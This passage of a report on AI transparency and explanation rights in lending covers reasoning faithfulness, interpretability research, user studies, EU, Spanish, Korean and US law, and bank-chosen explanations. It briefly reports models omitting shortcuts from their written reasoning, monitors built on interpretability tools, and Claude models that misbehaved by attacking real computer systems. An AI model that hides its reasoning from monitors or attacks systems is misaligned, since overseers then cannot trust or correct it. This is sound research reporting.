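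Written reasoning can still be useful. At the end of Google's run, nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its reasoning. An auditor who reads the reasoning behind thousands of loan decisions would probably catch a bad practice even if it appeared in only a quarter of the decisions it affected. An applicant has only one decision to read and can't tell whether its reasoning leaves out what mattered. So the same text can be good evidence for an auditor but poor evidence for her. If the text doesn't mention a factor, that isn't evidence for either of them that the factor played no part.

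### What researchers can read inside a network

Researchers can look at a model's internal activity instead of trusting what it writes. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have teams that do this, and these teams have everything disclosure could give them, including the weights and training records, as well as the computers to run experiments.

Anthropic's team long aimed to understand its networks completely, by breaking each one down into parts that people could interpret and then describing how the parts produce its behaviour. Lindsey reports that the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The reasons given include the worry that models will reveal less of their thinking in what they write, and a growing need to investigate misbehaviour. Explaining a network completely has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into ordinary text has gone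 better, and Anthropic now bases some of the monitors on its deployed models on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, away from what Smith and seven colleagues call "ambitious reverse-engineering" in their post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

This is strong evidence that disclosure can fail to bring understanding. Defenders of disclosure rely on experts to interpret a system for everyone else. Here, some of the best experts in the world have full access to the networks and still can't fully explain them. The case clearly illustrates Burrell's distinction between opacity from lack of skill and opacity from complexity.

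Experts may still learn something from access. Lindsey describes investigations into why Claude models misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems. These investigations often depend on finding out what drove a particular decision, which is closer to the applicant's question than a complete account of the network would be. Loan networks are also much smaller than language models, so an expert with access may get further with them. But a translation of internal activity into text is itself an explanation, so researchers have to test its accuracy as they would for any other explanation.

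### Whether people can use a model they can see

Complex networks are hard for everyone to understand, so a fairer test of disclosure uses models that people could in principle follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four such experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevented them from choosing their predictions after seeing the results.

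Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model much like the bank's scoring rule. Each participant saw a model with either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants could see the formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in what people did had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

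In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the formula with two inputs guessed best, but those who saw the formula with eight inputs guessed worse than people who saw no formula. The extra information seems to have overwhelmed them. This comparison was not among the registered hypotheses, though the same pattern appeared in the second experiment.

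So a short, visible rule helps people predict a model's decisions, which the refused applicant needs to do if she wants to know how to qualify. This favours Rudin's advice to use simple models and show them to people. It also suggests that the rule has to be very simple. Eight coefficients are few by a bank's standards, but publishing a formula with that many can apparently leave people less able to predict the model than if they had learned only from examples of its predictions.

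The results for catching errors were worse. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The researchers found the same result in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices scaled down to those of a typical American home.

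Seeing the formula did not help people decide when to rely on the model either. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better to accept the model's predictions, but those who saw the short formula changed them as much as those whose model used a hidden formula with eight inputs. In the first experiment, those who saw the short formula reported slightly more confidence in the model but did not follow its predictions more closely.

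In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who had seen it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula practically disappeared. It seems that the formula had distracted people from the apartment's unusual features, and that they could use the formula once something drew their attention back to those features.

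A loan officer who reviews the applicant's refusal is in a similar position. If the bank shows the officer the scoring rule and the score of 14 first, the officer may check the arithmetic and overlook that the applicant starts a much better-paid job next month. It would probably be better for the officer to read the application and form a view before seeing the score. The participants were not trained loan officers, and nobody's home depended on their answers, so the effect may be smaller in a bank. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an officer who can see the rule will notice its mistakes.

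These experiments support, in an unusual way, the view that disclosure can fail to produce understanding. The people who saw the formulas could follow them, and many learned to predict the short one, but they failed to use that knowledge when the model went wrong. Publishing or simplifying a model does not solve this problem.

### Whether explanations help people decide

Explaining each decision may not help people any more reliably than showing them the model. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), an early laboratory study, divided 30 people into three groups to try out an app that recommended food. One group got real explanations, another got explanations with no content, and the last got none. People reported about as much trust with the empty explanations as with the real ones. The result is only suggestive because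 the study was so small, but it means that a bank can't show its letters are informative by asking applicants whether they trust them.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether real explanations improve decisions. They had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 reviews of cases from five risk datasets, two of which concerned credit. Participants always saw the model's score, and in most reviews they also saw a SHAP chart with written reasons. They then decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence and, if they had seen an explanation, said whether it was clear or confusing.

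The table gives results for four of the eight versions of SHAP. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation, and those for confidence and correct decisions are relative to no explanation.

| What SHAP puts in place of a missing input | Deletion test (lower is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Correct decisions |
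|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Values drawn separately from other people's records | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from people who resemble this one | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values from altered copies with a different output | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved the decisions. Confidence was higher with every version, but the increase was clear for only some. These included the last two in the table, which raised the odds of greater confidence by more than half without changing accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

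The zero version did best on the deletion test, but people found it the most confusing. When the researchers compared individual explanations, they also found that higher scores on the standard technical tests were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few inputs were associated with lower confidence, which is surprising given Miller's finding that people prefer one or two reasons. An accurate explanation may therefore not be one that people find clear, and a bank that tests only for accuracy won't know whether anyone can use the explanations.

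The finding about accuracy is less certain than it looks. For the version that people found clearest, the margin of error for the odds of a correct decision runs from about a fifth lower to about 70% higher than without an explanation, so there could be a moderate benefit. The study also provides little evidence about explanations in general, since everyone who saw an explanation saw a SHAP chart.

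The rise in confidence matters most where human review is supposed to protect people. If the applicant appeals, an officer who has seen a SHAP chart may uphold the refusal more confidently without judging the case any better. The applicant would then have received an explanation and a hearing, but might be no more likely to get a mistake corrected than before.

Her task also differs from the officer's. She needs to work out how to qualify or whether to complain, rather than predict who will repay, and most of these experiments did not test whether people like her can do that from an explanation. A study cited by Günther and colleagues is somewhat encouraging about working out how to qualify, because people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they covered a range of values instead of a single one. An Explanation Card would add this kind of advice to the bank's letter, such as "A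 balance of at least $14,000, at any income from $50,000 to $60,000."

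## How courts and statutes relate disclosure to explanation

An applicant who gets no explanation, or doubts the one she gets, may have to rely on the law. In 2025 European judges decided one case about what a company must explain to a person it has scored, and another about whether an explanation can substitute for source code. Judges and legislators have given different people different duties, and each law uses "transparency" for a different mix of those duties. They have not adopted a single view of how transparency and explainability are related.

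### Transparency and explanation in the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, makes transparency a basic principle for handling personal data. It uses the word mostly to mean that people can understand what they are told. Article 12 requires organizations to give people information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form" and in plain language. A bank that sent the refused applicant its network's weights would not meet that standard.

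Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under Article 22, people can usually also contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

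These articles do not mention a right to an explanation, which appears only in recital 71 of the preamble. Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not create duties, so lawyers disputed for years whether the right existed. Shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, thought opinion had shifted in favour of the right. Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had read Article 15 as covering both the method behind a score and "the reasons for a certain result". The Court largely ended the dispute in February 2025 with its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

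### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had scored her automatically and found her credit standing insufficient. The data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of its scoring. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to withhold any further information.

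The company had sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. The company gave her no more information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued the city.

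The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

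The court had good reason to want a way to check the company's explanation. The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the company's actual profile of her had led to the refusal. The court feared that if nobody could verify an explanation, companies could give false ones and the right would be useless. It asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to reveal.

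### Why a formula was not enough

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result. It argued mainly from the purpose of that right, since CK was entitled to contest the decision and people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The judges also compared translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Polish, while the English and German words can also suggest intelligibility. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so a company cannot choose to satisfy only one of them.

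The company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. "[T]he mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because it would not be concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. If CK's score differed from her actual profile, the company also had to explain the difference.

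The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the bank can probably satisfy the GDPR without replacing its network with a model that people can follow.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. They rule out a letter that cites the applicant's balance when the network based its decision on her postcode. They also seem to rule out a justification that a separate language model writes afterwards, however well argued. The padded explanations of Zhong, Chen and Rudin are a harder case because each contains a real rule, but a judge might well object to the padding.

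The bank must also tell the applicant that it used her postcode, even if it would prefer to mention only her balance. The critics of explanation worried that the bank could choose a convenient reason. This duty makes that harder but still possible, because a list of several hundred inputs would not show her which ones mattered, and the judgment does not settle how many counterfactuals she can demand.

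This reasoning is closest to the view that transparency and explainability matter as means of justifying and challenging decisions. The judges worked out what the company had to tell CK from what she was entitled to do with the information, without needing a theory of how the two concepts are related.

### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Protecting trade secrets or other people's data may justify withholding some information, but it should not lead to a refusal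 of all information.

This partly answers the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. CK has no automatic right to a year of other people's scores, but a judge can look at disputed material without showing it to her and compare it with what the company told her. Busuioc and colleagues wanted supervisory authorities to have similar access. Here, though, the company must hand over the material because it claims the material is protected. If the bank sends the applicant a plausible but false letter and never mentions trade secrets, she may not suspect that the letter needs checking.

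### Three articles of the AI Act

The GDPR right does not cover every refusal. If a loan officer makes the decision after considering the network's score along with other evidence, the bank can argue that the decision did not rest solely on automated processing. The AI Act covers some of these cases.

Recital 27 of the Act follows the 2019 expert group in treating explainability as part of transparency. It describes transparency as developing and using AI systems "in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability", while making people aware that they are dealing with AI and informing them of their rights. The articles themselves divide the work differently:

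| Provision | Who informs whom | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system informs the deployer | Instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and on how to interpret its output |
| Article 50 | Providers and deployers of certain systems inform the people who encounter them | Notice that they are dealing with AI, or with content that AI has generated |
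| Article 86 | The deployer informs an affected person who asks | The role of the system in the decision, and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". This is transparency in the sense of understanding, but it is the bank that must be able to understand the output, so the software company could comply fully without the applicant learning anything.

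Article 50 mostly requires disclosing a single fact. If the applicant asks the bank's chatbot about her loan, she is entitled to know that she is talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The article does not entitle her to know why the bank refused her.

Article 86 gives her the right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, says that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does. So she relies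 on the GDPR if the network refuses her automatically, and on the AI Act if an officer refuses her based on the network's score.

### Whether the final text settles the relation

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act included no right to an explanation and did not settle whether explainability was a separate duty. It required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. One could argue that this duty already included explainability, because nobody can interpret a refusal without an explanation of it. But the draft could also mean that the software company only had to supply good instructions, and that nobody had to explain anything to the applicant.

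Under the final text of the Act, a deployer has a separate duty to explain, which it cannot meet just by passing on the provider's instructions. The Act's layout also suggests that explanation is separate from transparency. The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists the right to an explanation in a section called "Remedies", several chapters after the transparency obligations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 1 also lists the requirements for high-risk systems separately from the "harmonised transparency rules".

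However, the AI Act's headings are weak evidence of how transparency and explainability relate, and recital 27 still includes explainability in transparency. Article 13 has "transparency" in its title but is among the requirements for high-risk systems, not in the chapter on transparency. It also requires providers to describe, where applicable, any features of a system that help explain its output. Lawmakers have therefore decided who must give an explanation to whom, but not whether an unexplainable system can be transparent.

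How much Article 86 requires is also unclear. BEUC argues that the judgment in CK's case should guide its interpretation, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and serve fundamental rights. It wants explanations to help people recognize breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. It cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that the content of transparency often depends on the right it supports.

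The first part of this argument is persuasive, but the second would turn an explanation of one refusal into a report on how the bank runs its network. The phrase "the main elements of the decision taken" does not naturally include test records or staffing arrangements, and BEUC itself asks for official guidelines to establish its wider reading.

### When the duties apply

An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 13. According to its preamble, technical standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

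Even then, systems already on the market may be exempt. According to the preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations as long as the design remains unchanged. A software company that sells its loan network in 2027 might therefore not have to meet Article 13 until it significantly changes the design.

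Article 50 has generally applied since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

Article 86 already applies, going by the wording of the amended rule on dates. That rule, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, says the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for the parts it lists. The postponed parts are Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

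The bank could still argue that an applicant cannot use Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and lawmakers postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. She could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too. Her reading fits the wording of Article 113 better. Oddly, though, it lets her demand an explanation of the network's role more than a year before the Act requires the bank to tell her that it used a network, because that requirement is in one of the postponed sections.

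### The BOSCO case

Unlike CK, who had too little explanation, the Spanish non-profit Civio was offered plenty of explanatory material but wanted the program itself. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, issued by Spain's supreme court (Tribunal Supremo) on 11 September 2025, concerned BOSCO, a government program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Electricity companies enter an applicant's details, and the program reports whether she meets the requirements for a vulnerable consumer. The companies have to follow the result, and the program gives no reasons for a negative one.

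Civio asked for BOSCO's source code to check reports from people the program had turned down, according to FSFE (2026), an association that promotes free software. Civio told the court that the program wrongly refused some widows and required large families to provide a form of consent that the regulations did not mention. Civio (2025) says it made its first request in 2018.

In 2019, Spain's transparency council offered a compromise under which Civio could have the program's technical specification, test results and other documents describing how it worked, but not its code. Two courts upheld this, accepting that the code was the state's intellectual property and that attackers could use it to reach databases with people's tax records, disabilities or history as victims of gender violence.

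The Tribunal Supremo overruled them and ordered the government to provide the code. It accepted that copyright protected BOSCO, but noted that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That purpose matters much less when the state writes a program to carry out its own laws. The government could also reduce the risk of misuse by requiring Civio to keep the code confidential or use it only for agreed purposes.

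On security, the government had relied on an expert report stating that disclosing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious. The judges replied that if this were enough to justify secrecy, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. They added that outside scrutiny can also improve security, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

The judges held that the government's functional explanation of BOSCO did not provide enough transparency, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program followed the legal requirements. They also noted that the GDPR's explainability requirement is not the same as a duty to give access to source code, although it does not rule out such access. In their account, "algorithmic transparency" can require access to an algorithm's main features or to its code, depending on the case, and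 public bodies must also explain their algorithms in terms that people understand. Transparency is thus broader than explanation, which may provide only part of it.

BOSCO is better evidence than the European Central Bank for the objection that explanations replace disclosure. For more than six years, the authorities treated documents about the program as an adequate substitute for the program. The case is less informative about private companies, though, because Civio relied on a law about public information, which gives nobody access to a private bank's network, and because a private company's commercial interest in secrecy would weigh more heavily than the state's did.

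The other limit is technical. BOSCO applies fixed legal rules, so a programmer can compare its code with the regulations line by line. If the government had used a neural network, Civio could have tested it on invented households but could not have worked out the requirements by reading its weights.

The refused widows need reasons that they can understand and contest, whereas Civio needs the code to find errors that may affect thousands of households. In 2024 Spain's data protection authority classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under the GDPR, which suggests that each widow can also ask for an explanation of her own case.

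### Separate duties in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, separates disclosure from explanation more clearly than the EU's law does. Article 31, on transparency, requires businesses that offer products or services using high-impact or generative AI to tell users so in advance, and to label what generative AI produces. High-impact AI includes systems that screen loan applications.

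Article 34 covers explanation as one of the duties for high-impact AI. It requires businesses to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining, as far as technically feasible, the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to develop the system. Transparency in this statute therefore means disclosing that AI is in use, and a business can meet that duty even if nobody can explain its system.

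The words "technically feasible" could allow a Korean lender to argue that it can say little about why a complex network refused an application, because nobody knows how to explain more. Under the GDPR, CK's case rules out complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation. The Korean law therefore divides duties more clearly than the GDPR but may give applicants a weaker right to an explanation.

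### When one duty satisfies the other

Disclosure can satisfy a duty to explain if the person can understand the reasons from what she is sent. The judges in CK's case rejected a complex formula as an explanation, but the bank's old scoring rule is simple. If the bank sent the applicant the rule, her figures and a sentence on how they produced a score of 14, it would probably have explained its refusal. Disclosing the network in the same way would not explain a refusal. If the government sent BOSCO's code to a refused widow who cannot read programs, that would not explain her refusal either, even though Civio's programmers can understand the code.

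An explanation can satisfy a duty to disclose if it contains all the information the law requires. A bank that tells an applicant which data it used and how they affected the result may have given her the "meaningful information" that the GDPR requires, without publishing anything. But an explanation cannot replace disclosure when the purpose of disclosure is to check that explanation. For example, even a full description of a scoring rule would not reveal a typing error in the program that applies it.

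## How explanation requirements could support enforcement

A right to an explanation has little effect unless someone enforces it, but explanations can also help people enforce other laws, such as bans on discrimination in lending. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) makes this case and compares explanation with two other ways of holding the operators of AI systems to account, statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees. Guarantees work only where someone can define good behaviour exactly. Statistics can show that a bank refuses too many women, but not what went wrong in one woman's case.

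In their account, an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases led to different decisions or different cases led to the same one. Like Esposito, they distinguish explanation from transparency, because a bank can answer such questions without tracing every signal through its network.

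Explanations cost money, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues do not want to require them for every decision. They find that people generally demand an explanation when a decision has affected someone else, when knowing about an error would be worthwhile, and when there is some reason to suspect one. But someone who is refused a loan may have no reason to suspect an error until she has an explanation. Legislators can avoid this problem by making lenders give reasons for every refusal, as they have in the United States.

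### From suspicion to remedy

In the earlier example, the applicant's letter mentions only her balance, although the network would also have accepted her if she had lived in a different postcode. Suppose most people in her district belong to an ethnic minority.

Somebody first has to notice that something may be wrong. If the bank had recorded her balance incorrectly, she could have noticed from the letter or from a copy of her data, but neither reveals the effect of her postcode. A campaign group or an authority is more likely to spot that effect, using data on many decisions to compare refusal rates across districts. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the US Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can also serve as proxies for unfair lending. Either explanation or disclosure may be enough to raise suspicion, depending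 on the fault.

The applicant then asks for reasons, and this is where she needs an explanation. She may have to ask the software company as well as the bank. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) recounts that, in the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when it strongly influences whether someone gets a contract. If she asks directly whether her postcode made a difference, even an evasive answer gives an authority something to follow up.

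The bank's explanation is useful to the authority as a claim it can test. Testing it requires disclosure, though only to the authority, which needs the application as the bank entered it, the version of the network that scored it, and a way to run that network. An official can then change only the postcode and run the application again.

The breach determines what the authority must prove next. If the bank had a duty to give accurate reasons, a mismatch between the letter and the network may be enough proof. Discrimination is harder to prove, because the test shows that the postcode mattered but not why the designers included postcodes or whether postcodes help to predict repayment. The authority needs the design records to find out, as well as the bank's justification for using postcodes, so this step requires both disclosure and explanation.

 

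In the United States, a recent change to Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has made a lender's reasons more important to discrimination claims. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, reports that a revision effective from 21 July 2026 states that the Act does not cover disparate impact, the harm that a neutral-looking practice does to a protected group. On that reading, a gap in refusal rates is not enough, and a claimant must show that the lender treated people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact claims are still possible under many state laws, according to the law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

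Finally, the authority orders a remedy. It can fine the bank for a bad letter without more information, but repairing the network requires further disclosure. If the bank deletes the postcode, the applicant's rent may identify her district almost as well, so the authority has to test the revised network too. The applicant also needs a new decision, with reasons if the bank refuses her again. Authorities can also stop a system. In September 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, Austria's data protection authority restricted automated scoring by the credit agency KSV1870 and ordered disclosure from the agency and the energy supplier that had relied on its score. The privacy group noyb had filed its complaint about 13 months earlier.

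### The American duty to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons in writing or explain how to get them. Congress added this requirement in 1976, partly because lenders who know they must explain themselves have less freedom to discriminate. It also wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes and learn how to improve their credit.

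The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained what this means for complex models in a circular (Federal Register, 2022). Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for their decision, so the bank cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official interpretations, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered and include every principal factor. If a sample form does not list the right reason, the lender cannot just tick the closest one. However, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the United States, "your balance" could therefore be an adequate reason, even without the counterfactual that would tell her how much to save.

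The bureau concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It rejected the defence that a model is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a footnote, it added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The duty to explain therefore limits which models a lender may use, much as Rudin advocates.

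CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on sample forms. But the circular had never created legal duties of its own, and withdrawing it did not repeal the Act. NCLC's list of the three major changes in the 2026 revision does not include the duty to give reasons. The bank still owes the applicant specific reasons, but she can no longer cite a current statement from the bureau that complexity is no excuse.

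It is unclear whether federal agencies will enforce this duty. The campaign group Better Markets says that AI guidance from the OCC, a federal bank regulator, ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes. These duties mainly concern disclosure and complement the federal one. An applicant could find a wrong balance in the data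 and learn from the letter whether it affected the decision.

### Two German fines

German authorities have already punished lenders for failing to explain automated decisions. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against an unnamed financial company in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company had automatically refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing. When the customers asked why, it did not adequately meet its GDPR duties to inform them. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process. The company accepted the fine.

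In an earlier case, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 on 31 May 2023 over an automated credit card refusal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes the commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that companies must justify such decisions in a "valid and comprehensible manner".

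The Hamburg announcement mentions no finding of discrimination. The authority could act on the inadequate answers alone, which is a considerable advantage of a duty to explain. Customers who could never have proved bias in a model could still show that they had asked a question and received a poor answer. But both companies gave too little information, so the cases do not show whether an authority could catch a bank that sends a full, fluent but misleading explanation.

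### When the bank chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) worry about this situation in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish cooperative contexts, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. An engineer debugging a network wants the most revealing explanation available, while a bank that expects the applicant to use its explanation against it wants one she cannot contest.

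This would matter less if each decision had one correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that for a complicated black box there is generally no unique "true internal reason", even for an expert with full access. There are only different ways to summarize the model's behaviour, and the bank controls several choices that affect the summary:

- **The method.** LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods measure different things. For a common type of black box trained on German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.
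- **The settings.** LIME's results depend on how it creates and weights the altered copies, and counterfactuals depend on how one measures the size of a change.
- **The model.** Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a typical person under one model also worked under another.
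- **The reference data.** SHAP compares a person with a group of other people, and the bank can choose the group.

The bank's old scoring rule shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. The applicant lost 4 points for her income and 8 for her balance when compared with the average applicant, who had an income of $70,000 and a balance of $12,000. Suppose the bank compares her only with applicants under 35, whose average income is $80,000 and average balance is $5,000. She now loses 2 × (8 − 5) = 6 points for her income and 5 − 4 = 1 for her balance. The main reason for her refusal changes from her balance to her income, although the rule, her application and the method are the same. Both calculations are correct, so an authority cannot call either one false.

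Bordt and colleagues argue that an authority's examiner would do better to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model herself. Even the most basic check on an explanation, whether it has anything to do with the model, requires permission to run the model. With that permission, she can look for discrimination directly, using tests and data of her own choice, whereas the bank has no interest in highlighting its own faults. Access to the source code and training data would let her check that the bank had applied its explanation method properly, but not that it had chosen the correct explanation, because there isn't one. If society is unwilling to give the bank any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to forbid black boxes in favour of interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

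The argument is convincing about feature attributions but weaker against counterfactuals, because an examiner can check them. The bank can still pick a harmless counterfactual from a hundred, though, as it did when it mentioned the balance and not the postcode.

Access doesn't make explanations entirely redundant. An examiner can't investigate every refusal, and a strange or evasive letter may bring a case to her attention. Applicants also need reasons for their own purposes, and somebody has to check that those reasons are true. Bordt and colleagues themselves point out that people have more incentive to explain honestly when they expect a long relationship. An applicant may deal with the bank once, but a supervisor deals with it for years and can compare its letters.

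### Confidential access for authorities

To test a model themselves, examiners need a legal right to access it. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency*, argues that the EU's AI Act gives them this right. The Act follows an idea that the legal scholar Frank Pasquale called qualified transparency, in which a trusted body sees everything but must keep it confidential.

The main enforcement bodies are the national market surveillance authorities. For a high-risk system such as the bank's network, the provider must give them full access to the documentation that the Act requires and to the data it used for training, validation and testing. They can also make a reasoned request for the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Under related product rules, they can carry out unannounced inspections. Bodies that protect fundamental rights,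 such as data protection authorities, can also obtain the documentation, and can ask a market surveillance authority to organize tests if the documentation is not enough to determine whether a breach occurred. If a provider does not correct certain faults in time, the market surveillance authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn.

These powers go well beyond what the applicant could obtain, but Söderlund identifies several limits. Providers of most systems on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring systems, may assess their own compliance, so an outside examiner may not look at the network until after it has refused people. Authorities must supervise a very wide range of systems, and governments have often underfunded the bodies that enforce the GDPR. Differences in funding could also leave people better protected in one country than in another.

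Access also does not make the network less complex, so the right to organize tests may matter more than the right to read code. Because lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements, the software company does not have to prepare most of the documentation for a credit network until December 2027.

### Who decides what is secret

Companies may still try to withhold material as a trade secret. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that an independent authority, not the company, should decide whether such a claim succeeds. They draw on the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case and on *Antea Polska*, a decision about public contracts, in which the judges held that an authority may not accept a bidder's claim of secrecy unless the bidder substantiates it. Even if the claim succeeds, the authority should disclose the essential content in a neutral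 form as far as possible.

Margoni and King derive three principles from these cases. First, no company is automatically exempt, so a company must show that disclosure would reveal a genuine trade secret and that secrecy is necessary. Second, an authority assesses each claim in a reasoned decision that courts can review. Third, the company must still give people enough intelligible information to exercise their rights, whatever remains secret.

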